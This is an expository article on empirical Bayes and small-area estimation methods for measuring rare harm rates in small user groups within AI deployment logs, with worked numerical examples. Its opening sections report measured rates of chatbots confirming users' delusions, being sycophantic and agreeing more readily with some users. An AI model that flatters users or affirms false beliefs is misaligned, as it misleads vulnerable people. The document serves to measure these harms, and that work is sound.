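# Empirical Bayes estimates of rare harm rates for small demographic groups in AI deployment logs

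## The problem of small groups and rare harms

Deployment logs are records of the real use of an AI system, such as users' conversations with a chatbot. AI companies and outside researchers search these logs for harms, for example a chatbot assuring a delusional user that the delusion is true, and count how often each occurs. Often they want to know this for one demographic group, a set of users who share one or more traits, such as Spanish speakers aged 13 to 15. But many serious harms occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and many groups supply only a few hundred or a few thousand conversations. The count for such a group will probably be zero, one or two, depending largely on chance.

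Empirical Bayes estimation is a family of statistical methods that make the estimated harm rate for a small group less variable by moving it part of the way towards the rate in other groups. The methods use data from all the groups to determine how far to move each estimate.

### How researchers count harms in logs

Researchers use a language model to read deployment logs because a million conversations are too many for people to read, and users would object to people reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, built for this purpose and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushes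 back on the user. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones into clusters of similar content. Outside researchers receive the tallies and cluster descriptions, but not the conversations. For a harm, the model usually grades each conversation on a severity scale, with a written description of each grade. The resulting labels contain errors, including false alarms.

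A count of harms means little without the number of chances for harm to occur. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but detection may also have improved, or twice as many people may be using them. A company that holds its own logs can at least count its traffic, but it still has to choose whether to measure harm as a share of messages, conversations or users. Conversations are a common choice, and a group's harm rate is then the share of its conversations in which a defined harm occurs.

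How common a behaviour appears can depend a good deal on the unit of measurement. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps, grouping everything one child typed into one app on one day as an "app-day". Requests for sexual material or information came from 15.67% of the children and appeared in 3.23% of app-days. Sexual role-play involved a similar share of children, 16.18%, but appeared in 15.09% of app-days, nearly five times as many. This is because the children who engaged in role-play did so on about 12 app-days each, compared with fewer than three for those who made the requests.

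### Published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimated shares of messages are lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.03% for attachment, and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts, a broader category that includes implicit signs. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can shift numbers this low significantly, and that its estimates may change materially.

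These are rates of distress among users, not rates at which ChatGPT answers distressed users badly. The main source for a rate that also covers the chatbot's conduct is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who used Anthropic's tool to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which means that a conversation may distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or hand the AI decisions and actions that ought to express the user's values.

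A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. An example of severe reality distortion potential is the AI confirming a user's belief in a government plot. Sharma and colleagues compared the grades with human ones, and over 95% were within one step. That standard is loose for studying mainly severe cases, because a "severe" that should have been a "moderate" still counts as agreement.

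Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe forms, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand. These rates measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, probably an undercount, since people rarely return to a chat to report what happened next. Small percentages can still represent many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% is about 76,000 conversations.

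The rates also vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any form occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A group that mostly discusses relationships will therefore tend to have a higher harm rate than one that mostly writes code, even if Claude treats both groups identically.

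Later figures concern sycophancy, a milder problem in which the model agrees or praises too readily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, which remained after a sample of one million was filtered for unique users. Roughly 6% of them sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The sycophantic guidance conversations made up only about half a percent of the filtered sample, so the choice of denominator matters here too.

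Very few published harm rates are broken down by demographic group. The fullest breakdown by gender, country and age comes from Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, who collected 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had a language model grade the health information in each for privacy risk. The model rated the risk high or extreme in 4.1% of women's conversations and 3.4% of men's. The rate was 5.5% in Brazil and 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries. Maheux and colleagues give rates by age, but only for what children type, because they could not see the chatbots' replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports on the model's behavior and finds that when users voiced a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women 19 percentage points more often than with men, though agreement is not always a harm. *How People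 Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers only use, comparing the topics that men and women raise in the same four countries, and none of the gender differences remains significant after statistical correction. None of this work gives a rate for a severe harm in a small group, which is what a safety team would most want.

### The arithmetic of scarcity

Suppose a group's true rate of severe reality distortion potential is 0.076%, the same as in Claude's traffic as a whole, and the group has 2,000 conversations. The expected number of cases is 2,000 × 0.00076, or 1.52. When cases are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.52), or 22%. The chance of exactly one case is 33%, of two 25%, and of three or more 20%.

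Counts of zero, one, two, and three or more harms in 2,000 conversations give estimated rates of zero, 0.05%, 0.10%, and 0.15% or more, none of which matches the true rate. Among fifty such groups with the same true rate, about eleven will show no harm at all, and about ten will show a rate roughly double the true one or higher. A table of the results would seem to contain safe groups and endangered groups, but every difference would be noise. Finding no cases is also weak evidence that a group is safe, since a group with none in 2,000 conversations could easily have a true rate as high as 0.15%.

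With k cases, a 95% interval extends about 1.96/√k of the estimate on either side. A margin of plus or minus 25% therefore requires (1.96/0.25)², or about 61 cases, which would take some 81,000 conversations at a rate of 0.076%. Halving the margin requires four times as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that one group's rate is double another's 0.076%, an analyst needs about 31,000 conversations from each group. The sample of 1.5 million conversations contains around 1,140 severe cases, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 6%, but a group that supplies one conversation in a thousand would be expected to have only about one.

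All of this assumes that the conversations are independent, but they often are not, because one person may contribute dozens. In Zaman and Hoque's data, users aged 55 to 64 have the highest rate of any age band, 4.5%, based on 720 conversations. If those conversations were independent, the uncertainty range would be roughly 3% to 6%, which includes the rates for all three bands between 25 and 54. But only eight people wrote them, and one frequent user with a chronic illness could account for most of the 32 or so risky conversations. The rate for people over 65 is 0.0%, based on five conversations by one user.

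Waiting for more data is sometimes a good option, but harm rates can change during the wait. A group that produces 2,000 conversations a week would take about 40 weeks to reach 81,000. OpenAI estimated that a single model update cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to increase between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, though the mix of people who send feedback may also have shifted. A rate measured over 40 weeks may therefore average over several older models and not include the current one.

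### Direct and pooled estimates

The direct and pooled estimates of a group's harm rate err in different ways. The direct estimate is the group's harm count divided by its number of conversations. At the other extreme, the pooled estimate gives every group the same rate, which is the total number of harms across all groups divided by the total number of conversations.

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true rate. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. The direct estimate has no bias if the labels are right and the conversations are a fair sample, but its variance is large in a small group. The pooled estimate has almost no variance because it uses so much data, but it is biased for any group whose true rate differs from the overall rate. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference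 between the estimate and the true rate, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Take a group whose true rate is 0.12%, more than half as high again as the overall 0.076%. The pooled estimate is too low by 0.044 percentage points, however much data the group supplies. The variance of the direct estimate is close to the true rate divided by the number of conversations, so it falls as the group grows. Taking the square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in percentage points:

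| Conversations in the group | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.077 | 0.044 |
| 6,200 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.024 | 0.044 |

At 2,000 conversations, the pooled estimate is much more accurate than the group's own observed rate, even though it ignores everything particular to this group. It loses that advantage at about 6,200 conversations. If the group's true rate were closer to the overall rate, the pooled estimate would stay more accurate up to a larger number of conversations.

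### What analysts usually do with small groups

The simplest policy is to leave small groups out. Anthropic drops any cluster, or any overlap between clusters, that falls below a minimum number of users, and it plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies. It does this to protect privacy, which is a sound reason because a sensitive finding about twenty identifiable people can hurt them. But the smallest groups are the first to disappear from the results, and a reader cannot tell whether a missing group had no problem or was too small to report.

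Merging groups keeps their data but blurs the differences between them, as when Maheux and colleagues put 98 children under ten into one group. In an invented example, a group of 1,000 conversations with a harm rate of 0.3% is merged with a group of 9,000 with a rate of 0.05%. The merged rate is 0.075%, which looks ordinary and hides the fact that one group's rate is six times the other's.

Giving every group the same rate hides all differences between groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a test set of 100 items, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every item right for the first group and every item wrong for the second scores 90%. The paper's remedy is disaggregated evaluation, assessing and reporting performance separately for each group. When harms are rare, however, separate reporting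 relies on the noisy direct estimates again. The pooled rate may have a lower average error, but it is most biased for the groups furthest from the average, including the high-rate groups a safety team is trying to find.

Shrinkage moves a group's direct estimate part of the way towards the pooled estimate, and moves it further when the group has less data. In the example of the group with 2,000 conversations and a true rate of 0.12%, giving a quarter of the weight to the direct estimate and three quarters to the pooled estimate produces a typical error of 0.038 percentage points, which is lower than the error of either estimate alone. The best weight depends on how far the group's true rate lies from the overall rate, which is unknown. Empirical Bayes therefore estimates how widely true rates vary across all the groups and uses that to set the weights.

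## How empirical Bayes shrinkage works

An empirical Bayes estimate of a harm rate uses a two-level model. The lower level describes how a group's harm count varies by chance, given the group's true rate. The upper level, the prior, describes how true rates vary between groups. For rare harms, statisticians often use a Poisson distribution for the counts and a gamma distribution for the true rates. Epidemiologists map disease rates with a version of this model that *On Bootstrap Averaging Empirical Bayes Estimators* (2017) credits to 1987 work by Clayton and Kaldor. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) describes a variant widely used to spot side effects in reports about medicines.

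### The gamma-Poisson estimator

Suppose a group has n conversations and a true harm rate r, and its number of harms y follows a Poisson distribution with mean nr. For a given y, the probability of that count is proportional to r^y × e^(−nr).

The gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape a and a "rate" b (not a harm rate). Its density at r is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br), its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². It suits harm rates because it covers only positive numbers and allows most groups to have low rates while a few have rates several times higher.

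Bayes' rule combines the two levels by multiplying the prior density by the probability of the observed count:

r^(a−1) e^(−br) × r^y e^(−nr) = r^(a+y−1) e^(−(b+n)r)

The result has the same form as the prior. It is a gamma distribution with shape a + y and rate b + n, and it describes what the analyst should believe about r after seeing the group's data. Its mean, which is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, is the shrinkage estimate:

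(a + y)/(b + n) = [n/(n + b)] × (y/n) + [b/(n + b)] × (a/b)

The right-hand side is a weighted average. The direct estimate y/n has weight n/(n + b), and the prior mean a/b has the remaining weight. Using the prior is like adding b imaginary conversations, containing a harms, to the group's record. Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016) call b the "ensemble sample size" in *Rgbp*, a paper on software for fitting such models. If a group has fewer than b conversations, its estimate moves more than halfway from y/n to the prior mean.

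In an invented example with a = 2 and b = 2,500, the prior mean is 0.8 harms per 1,000 conversations, and the standard deviation of the true rates is 0.57 per 1,000.

| Group | Conversations | Harms | Weight on own data | Direct estimate (per 1,000) | Shrinkage estimate (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 17% | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 500 | 2 | 17% | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| C | 50,000 | 60 | 95% | 1.20 | 1.18 |

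The direct estimates put Group A's harm rate at zero and Group B's at more than three times Group C's. After shrinkage, B's estimate is only slightly above C's. This is reasonable, since about 6% of groups with 500 conversations and an average harm rate would record two or more harms by chance. Group A's estimate after shrinkage is below the average but well above zero. If A had recorded no harms in 50,000 conversations, its estimate would have been 0.04 per 1,000.

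### The beta-binomial version

The number of harmful conversations, y, cannot exceed the total number of conversations, n, so its exact distribution is binomial rather than Poisson. The matching prior is the beta distribution, which covers only rates between 0 and 1 and has parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). The estimate becomes (α + y)/(α + β + n). *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (2017) uses this formula to smooth rates for individual suppliers, with a separate prior for each tariff category and year.

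With α = 2 and β = 2,498, the beta-binomial formula gives the same estimates for Groups A, B and C. The two formulas agree whenever α = a and α + β = b. The counts vary less by chance under the binomial, where their variance is 1 − r times as large. At 0.8 harms per 1,000, the difference is less than 0.1%, so an analyst who fits both priors to the same logs will get nearly the same estimates.

The choice between the Poisson and binomial models matters when problems are common. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality, and at that rate the Poisson variance is about 60% too large. An analyst using it would attribute too much of the difference between groups to chance and shrink the estimates too far. Tak and colleagues recommend the binomial model whenever the Poisson is only an approximation to it. The Poisson is the natural choice when one unit can contain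 several harms, as with harms per hour of use.

### Estimating the prior from all the groups

Empirical Bayes estimates a and b from the data of all the groups, whereas an analyst who chose them by judgment would be doing ordinary Bayesian estimation. The estimates usually come from one of two methods.

The method of moments estimates a and b by separating differences in the groups' true rates from chance variation in their direct estimates. Let m be the mean of the true rates and V their variance. If every group has n conversations, the variance of the direct estimates is, on average, V + m/n, where m/n is the part due to chance. The analyst can estimate V by calculating the variance of the direct estimates and subtracting m/n. Then b = m/V and a = m²/V.

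Suppose the direct estimates for many groups of 500 conversations have a mean of 0.8 harms per 1,000 conversations and a variance of 1.92 in the same units squared. Chance accounts for 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 of the variance, which leaves V = 0.32. This gives b = 0.8/0.32 = 2.5 thousand conversations and a = 0.8²/0.32 = 2, the prior in the example above. Chance therefore produces five sixths of the variance in the direct estimates, which is the same as the weight on the prior mean in the estimates for A and B.

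Real groups differ in size, so the analyst has to subtract a different amount of noise for each. One way is to set m to total harms divided by total conversations, and estimate V as the sum of (y − nm)² − nm over all groups, divided by the sum of n². *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the accuracy of language models on small sets of test questions. It averages the squared deviations minus the noise and replaces a negative result with zero.

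The subtraction assumes that conversations are independent. If a few heavy users produce most of a group's harms, chance variation is larger than m/n, and the excess inflates the estimate of V, so the analyst shrinks too little. Counting affected users instead of harmful conversations reduces this problem.

The other method is maximum likelihood. Averaging the Poisson probability of y over all the rates in the gamma prior gives a negative binomial distribution:

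P(y) = [Γ(a + y)/(Γ(a) y!)] × [b/(b + n)]^a × [n/(b + n)]^y

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The analyst calculates this probability for each group from its n and y, multiplies the results together, and uses a computer to find the a and b that maximize the product. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) fits airline demand on routes with few passengers this way. Clayton and Kaldor's version adds covariates, so each group has its own prior mean.

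*Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (2016) compares the two methods in simulations with groups of unequal size. As the number of groups grew, both approached the accuracy of an "oracle" estimator, whose parameters are the best possible given the true rates, faster than two competing methods that do not assume a gamma prior. But the simulated rates came from a gamma distribution, which favoured the methods that assume one.

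### Few groups, or no detectable variation

Small counts carry little information about how much true rates vary. Under the example's prior, 100 groups of 500 conversations each would include, on average, about 69 with no harms, 23 with one, 6 with two, and one or two with more. If all 100 groups had the same rate of 0.8 per 1,000, the averages would be 67, 27, 5 and 1. An analyst could hardly tell these situations apart, even though in the first some groups have true harm rates several times as high as others.

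A rough calculation suggests that the method of moments would give an estimate of V at or below zero about one time in six with 100 such groups, and about two times in five with 20. Making the groups larger helps much more than adding more tiny ones. At 500 conversations per group, the variance of the counts is 1.2 times their mean, but at 5,000 it is three times the mean, so 20 groups would usually be enough to detect the variation.

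When the estimate of V is zero, b is infinite and every group gets the pooled estimate, even a group as large as C, whose own data should get nearly all the weight. A zero estimate often means only that the counts were too small to show differences in risk between groups, so it is not evidence that all groups face the same risk.

Empirical Bayes cannot estimate the prior from a single group. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) prove in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* that no finite α and β maximise the beta-binomial likelihood for one group. If some but not all of the group's conversations contain harm, the likelihood keeps rising as the prior narrows around the group's own direct estimate, so the shrinkage estimate ends up equal to the direct one. The method of moments also fails, because one count cannot determine two parameters.

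With only a handful of groups, a solution may exist but give no shrinkage or total shrinkage. Tak and colleagues avoid these extremes by giving 1/b a flat prior and approximating the distribution of each group's shrinkage weight with a beta distribution, whose mean is always strictly between 0 and 1. Their Poisson model still needs at least two groups with non-zero counts, and the analyst must supply the prior mean from past studies or experts.

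The table below shows how much an error in b changes the estimates for the three invented groups when the prior mean stays at 0.8 per 1,000.

| b | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.87 | 1.19 |
| 2,500 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

Group C's estimate hardly changes with b, but Group B's nearly doubles between the largest b and the smallest. The groups that most need shrinkage therefore have the estimates that depend most on b, which is hard to estimate. An interval that treats the fitted a and b as exact will be too narrow.

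### Why accepting bias lowers the average error

Chance makes the highest direct estimates in a table too high on average, and the lowest too low. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) say that shrinking these estimates substantially reduces variance, which outweighs a moderate increase in bias.

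Under the gamma-Poisson model, the direct estimate has a mean squared error of m/n and the shrinkage estimate has one of m/(n + b), averaged over groups whose rates follow the prior. Robbins (1956) derived an equivalent result in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. In one of his examples, the true means average 10 with a variance of 1, and shrinkage divides the mean squared error by 11.

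With the invented prior, the square root of the mean squared error, in harms per 1,000, is as follows:

| Conversations per group | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate | Shrinkage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 2,500 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 50,000 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

For groups of 500 conversations, shrinkage is far better than the direct estimate but only slightly better than pooling, which gives every group the same rate. Its advantage over both is greatest for mid-sized groups of around b conversations. These figures assume that the analyst knows a and b. Errors in estimating them reduce the gain, and for the smallest groups could eliminate the advantage over pooling.

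### The James-Stein theorem

The formula above relies on the prior being right. A more surprising theorem from the same period needs no prior. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that when someone estimates three or more means at once, the usual estimates are not the best available, even if the means are unrelated. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, then gave an explicit estimator that improves on them.

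The simplest case has k independent observations, each from a normal distribution with its own unknown mean and a variance of 1. The analyst picks a target for each mean before seeing the data. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the observations and their targets. The James-Stein estimator multiplies each observation's distance from its target by 1 − (k − 2)/S. If k is at least three, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations, whatever the true means are. With only one or two means, no estimator can guarantee this improvement.

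The raw observations have an expected total squared error of k. For the James-Stein estimator, the total is 2 if every true mean equals its target, and it rises towards k as the true means move away from their targets. With 100 means whose distances from their targets are typically as large as the noise, the total is at most about 52. If the distances are typically ten times the noise, the bound is 99. The estimator therefore reduces the expected total error even for unrelated quantities, but the reduction is large only when the targets are close to the true means, which is why it matters whether groups resemble each other.

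*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested the method on baseball. It used the results of 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average (hits divided by times at bat) over the rest of the season. Because the players had equal numbers of at-bats, a transformation could bring all their variances close to 1. The estimator put 21% of the weight on the player's own record and 79% on the average of all 18.

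The total squared error on the transformed scale fell from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5, and the shrinkage estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He began at .400 and hit .346 over the rest of the season. His shrinkage estimate was .290, slightly further off than his initial average. Thurman Munson began at .178 and went on to hit .316. His shrinkage estimate of .244 was closer than his initial average, but it still had the largest error of the 18.

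Their paper also extends the method to unequal variances, which are closer to what deployment logs contain. It uses blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed prevalence, 29% above what its age mix predicted, also had the noisiest figure, and its estimate fell to 3.5% above prediction. The next city's figure was 21% above prediction and far less noisy, and its estimate fell only to 19% above.

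### What the theorem does not guarantee

The James-Stein guarantee covers only the expected total error over all the groups, so shrinkage can still make the error for one group much larger. Suppose 99 of 100 true means equal their targets and the remaining one lies ten standard errors from its target. Shrinkage then cuts the total squared error by about half, but it makes the expected squared error for the unusual group about 25 times as large. Stein calculated that, in general, this multiple can reach roughly a quarter of the number of groups.

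Shrinkage can also make harm rate estimates worse for unusual groups. Under the invented prior, it reduces the expected squared error for a group of 500 conversations if the group's true rate is between about 0.15 and 4.2 per 1,000, a range that includes 94% of groups. But if a group's true rate is 8 per 1,000, ten times the average, its shrinkage estimate will average only 2 per 1,000. The typical error will be 6.0 per 1,000, compared with 4.0 for the direct estimate. Such a group is extremely unlikely under this gamma prior, but a real set of users may contain one that the prior does not fit.

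The theorem also assumes normal data with equal variances, and harm counts of zero, one and two from groups of different sizes don't meet either assumption. For Poisson counts, *Multivariate Estimation of Poisson Parameters* (Stoltenberg and Hjort, 2019) reviews similar proofs from 1975 that some other estimators have lower expected loss than the raw counts, whatever the true means are. The proofs require at least three means if the loss is ordinary squared error, or at least two if each squared error is divided by the true mean.

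These estimators mostly shrink towards zero, which would be a poor choice for a safety team. In an example with 36 small rates of oil-well discovery, one estimator cut the total loss from 39.26 to 14.33. But its estimates added up to 12.97, while the true rates added up to 26.98 and the raw counts to 29. A company that treated harm counts this way could report less than half of the harm in its logs. Shrinking towards the pooled rate avoids this underestimate. The estimates then add up to exactly the observed total if all groups are the same size, and usually come close if sizes differ.

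Stoltenberg and Hjort found that estimators that shrink counts towards features of the data, such as the mean, can do far better than raw counts over a large range of true rates, but not over all of them. For several binomial rates, no uniformly better shrinkage estimator exists, a result that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Johnson in 1971. The case for gamma-Poisson or beta-binomial estimates of harm rates therefore depends on the prior being roughly right for the groups in question. The James-Stein theorem makes the general idea of shrinkage credible, but it doesn't show that the prior is right for those groups.

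### Robbins's formula and more flexible priors

A gamma prior is convenient, but nothing guarantees that true harm rates follow one. Robbins found a way to estimate them without choosing any shape for the prior. Suppose all groups are the same size. For any prior whatsoever, the best estimate of the expected number of harms in a group that recorded y is

(y + 1) × P(y + 1)/P(y)

where P(y) is the overall probability that a group records y harms. The formula works because multiplying the Poisson probability of y by its mean gives y + 1 times the probability of y + 1. Robbins replaced the unknown probabilities with the numbers of groups that actually recorded each count, N(y + 1) and N(y).

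In an invented example of 100 groups with 500 conversations each, 69 groups recorded no harms, 23 recorded one, 6 recorded two, and 2 recorded three. The estimate for a group with no recorded harms is 1 × 23/69, or a third of a harm per 500 conversations, which is 0.67 per 1,000. This matches the gamma-Poisson estimate for Group A, although the calculation does not use a gamma distribution.

The formula is unreliable for the higher counts, which matter more to a safety team. The two groups with three harms get an estimate of zero because no group recorded four. If one of them had recorded a fourth harm, the estimate for the group left with three would jump from zero to 8 per 1,000. Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu (2022), in *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods*, explain that this instability appears wherever few groups share a count, and that the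 estimates can fall as the count rises, which is impossible for a true Bayes estimate. *Empirical Bayes estimation* (2022) shows that when the prior has a heavy enough upper tail, so that very high rates are not especially rare, the errors may not shrink to zero even with unlimited groups.

A more stable approach is to estimate the prior itself without fixing its shape. Nonparametric maximum likelihood does this by finding the distribution of true rates that makes the observed counts most probable. This distribution is always a list of specific rates, each with a probability. An analyst then applies Bayes' rule with that list as the prior, so the estimates rise with the count, as they should, and the calculation can account for each group's size. *Empirical Bayes via ERM and Rademacher complexities* (2023) reports that this method matches the best achievable accuracy for both light-tailed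 and heavy-tailed priors, while Robbins's formula does so only for light-tailed ones.

Jana and colleagues tested an empirical Bayes estimator on 745 ice hockey players, predicting each player's goals in one season from the previous season's. The typical error was about 6.0 goals, compared with 8.6 for an estimator designed for the least favourable prior. Hockey players score often enough for their goal counts to show the shape of the prior, but groups with zero, one or two harms provide much less information about it, especially about the highest rates.

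The drug-safety variant is a compromise between the two approaches. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes the variant's prior as a mixture of two gamma distributions, so that one can represent ordinary rates and the other unusually high ones. Each distribution produces its own shrinkage estimate, and the weight on that estimate depends on how well the distribution predicts the observed count. The estimate for a group with a very high count therefore moves less towards the ordinary rate than it would under a single gamma distribution. The mixture has five parameters instead of two, and estimating them takes a large number of groups.

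## Borrowing from the groups that are most alike

So far, every group's estimate has moved towards the same number, the average over all groups. Group B recorded two harms in 500 conversations, and shrinking towards the average of 0.8 per 1,000 lowered its estimate from 4.0 to 1.33. But if B consists of Spanish speakers aged 13 to 15, and teenagers and Spanish speakers both tend to have above-average rates, then 0.8 is a poor guess at B's rate. An analyst would do better to shrink towards a synthetic estimate, the rate that a model fitted to all the groups predicts from B's traits. This approach comes from small-area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that produces figures for places or groups with too little data of their own.

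### The Fay-Herriot model

In the 1970s the US Census Bureau had to estimate income per head for local governments for a federal programme called General Revenue Sharing. Fay (2024), in *The Area-Level Model*, recalls that the 1970 census collected income data from only a 20% sample, or about 60 people in a village of 300. For places with fewer than 500 residents, the Bureau therefore used the county's figure instead. In 1979 Robert Fay and his colleague Roger Herriot published a method that used both the local sample and the county figure.

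Their model has two equations:

true value = z·β + v

direct estimate = true value + e

Here z is the list of a place's covariates and β holds the regression coefficients, so z·β is the synthetic estimate. The term v is the place's own departure from the regression, with variance V across places, and e is the sampling error, with variance ψ. The final estimate is

w × (direct estimate) + (1 − w) × (z·β), where w = V/(V + ψ)

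To fit the model, the analyst guesses V and runs a regression that weights each place by 1/(V + ψ). If the squared residuals are larger than V + ψ implies, the guess was too low, and the analyst repeats the regression with new values of V until the squared residuals match V + ψ. With no covariates, z·β is the overall mean and w equals n/(n + b), the weight in the gamma-Poisson formula.

Fay and Herriot's covariates were the county's income and, where the data passed quality checks, housing values and income reported on tax returns. Their estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, and the Bureau adopted them for places with fewer than 1,000 residents.

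The National Research Council's *Small-Area Estimation* (2011) includes a worked example by William Bell of the Census Bureau, who estimated child poverty rates in US states for 2004. One version of the model had a single covariate, a rough poverty rate calculated from tax returns. The full version added the share of people missing from tax returns, participation in food assistance and earlier census figures. The errors below are mean squared errors in squared percentage points:

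| State | Error of direct estimate | Error with one covariate | Weight on direct estimate | Error with all covariates | Weight on direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.8 | 61% |
| Mississippi | 12.0 | 3.9 | 26% | 2.9 | 13% |

These errors are calculated from the model, not by comparison with true poverty rates, but the table still shows how better covariates change the estimate. They explain more of the variation between states, which lowers V and gives each state's own survey less weight. With all the covariates, seven eighths of Mississippi's estimate comes from the regression, so the accuracy of that estimate depends mainly on whether the regression is right for Mississippi.

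The model doesn't suit rare harms as it stands, because it assumes the analyst knows each sampling variance ψ. Rao (2003), in *Some New Developments in Small Area Estimation*, calls this assumption restrictive and warns that when samples are small, ignoring the error in estimated variances can make the final estimates look far more accurate than they are. For harm counts, the usual estimate of ψ is y/n², which is zero for a group with no recorded harms. The formula would then give all the weight to that group's direct estimate, so its estimated harm rate would be exactly zero.

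### Poisson regression with a random effect

A Poisson regression avoids this problem by modelling the counts directly. The logarithm of a group's predicted rate μ is a sum of covariate terms:

log μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The true rate is μ multiplied by a random effect, a group-specific factor that accounts for whatever the covariates miss. Given that rate, the harm count follows a Poisson distribution, as before. The terms add on the logarithmic scale, so their effects on the rate multiply. In the invented example, suppose English-speaking adults have 0.6 harms per 1,000 conversations, being 13 to 15 multiplies the rate by 2.5, and speaking Spanish multiplies it by 1.6. The predicted rate for Group B is then 0.6 × 2.5 × 1.6, or 2.4 per 1,000.

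If the true rates of groups like B follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and the same b as before, its shape is a = bμ, and the estimate is

(bμ + y)/(b + n)

With b = 2,500, a is now 6 instead of 2, and B's estimate is (6 + 2)/(2,500 + 500), or 2.67 per 1,000 instead of 1.33. The table gives the estimate for B under both targets, what it would have been had B recorded no harms at all, and the estimate for Group C, which recorded 60 harms in 50,000 conversations. All figures are per 1,000:

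| Target | B with no harms | B with two harms | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 2.4 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.26 |

B's two recorded harms raise its estimate by 0.67, whichever target the analyst uses. Changing the target from users in general to other teenagers raises it by 1.33, so the analyst's judgment about whom B resembles affects the estimate twice as much as B's own logs do. For a large group like C, that judgment hardly changes the estimate.

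In practice b would change too. If the covariates explain half the variance in true rates between groups, b doubles to 5,000, and the weight on B's own data falls from 17% to 9%.

Wakefield (2007), in *Disease mapping and spatial regression with count data*, compares two ways to set the spread of the random effect, the version above and one in which the spread of true rates grows in proportion to the target. In the invented example, the second version keeps a at 2 and lowers b to 833 for groups like B, whose estimate becomes 3.00 instead of 2.67. Wakefield notes that the data will often be too sparse to show which version is right. A third option, which gives the logarithm of the random effect a normal distribution, is easy to extend but has no simple formula, so a computer has to do the averaging. For a yes-or-no outcome per conversation, Rao describes the equivalent logistic regression,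 which replaces log μ with the log-odds of harm.

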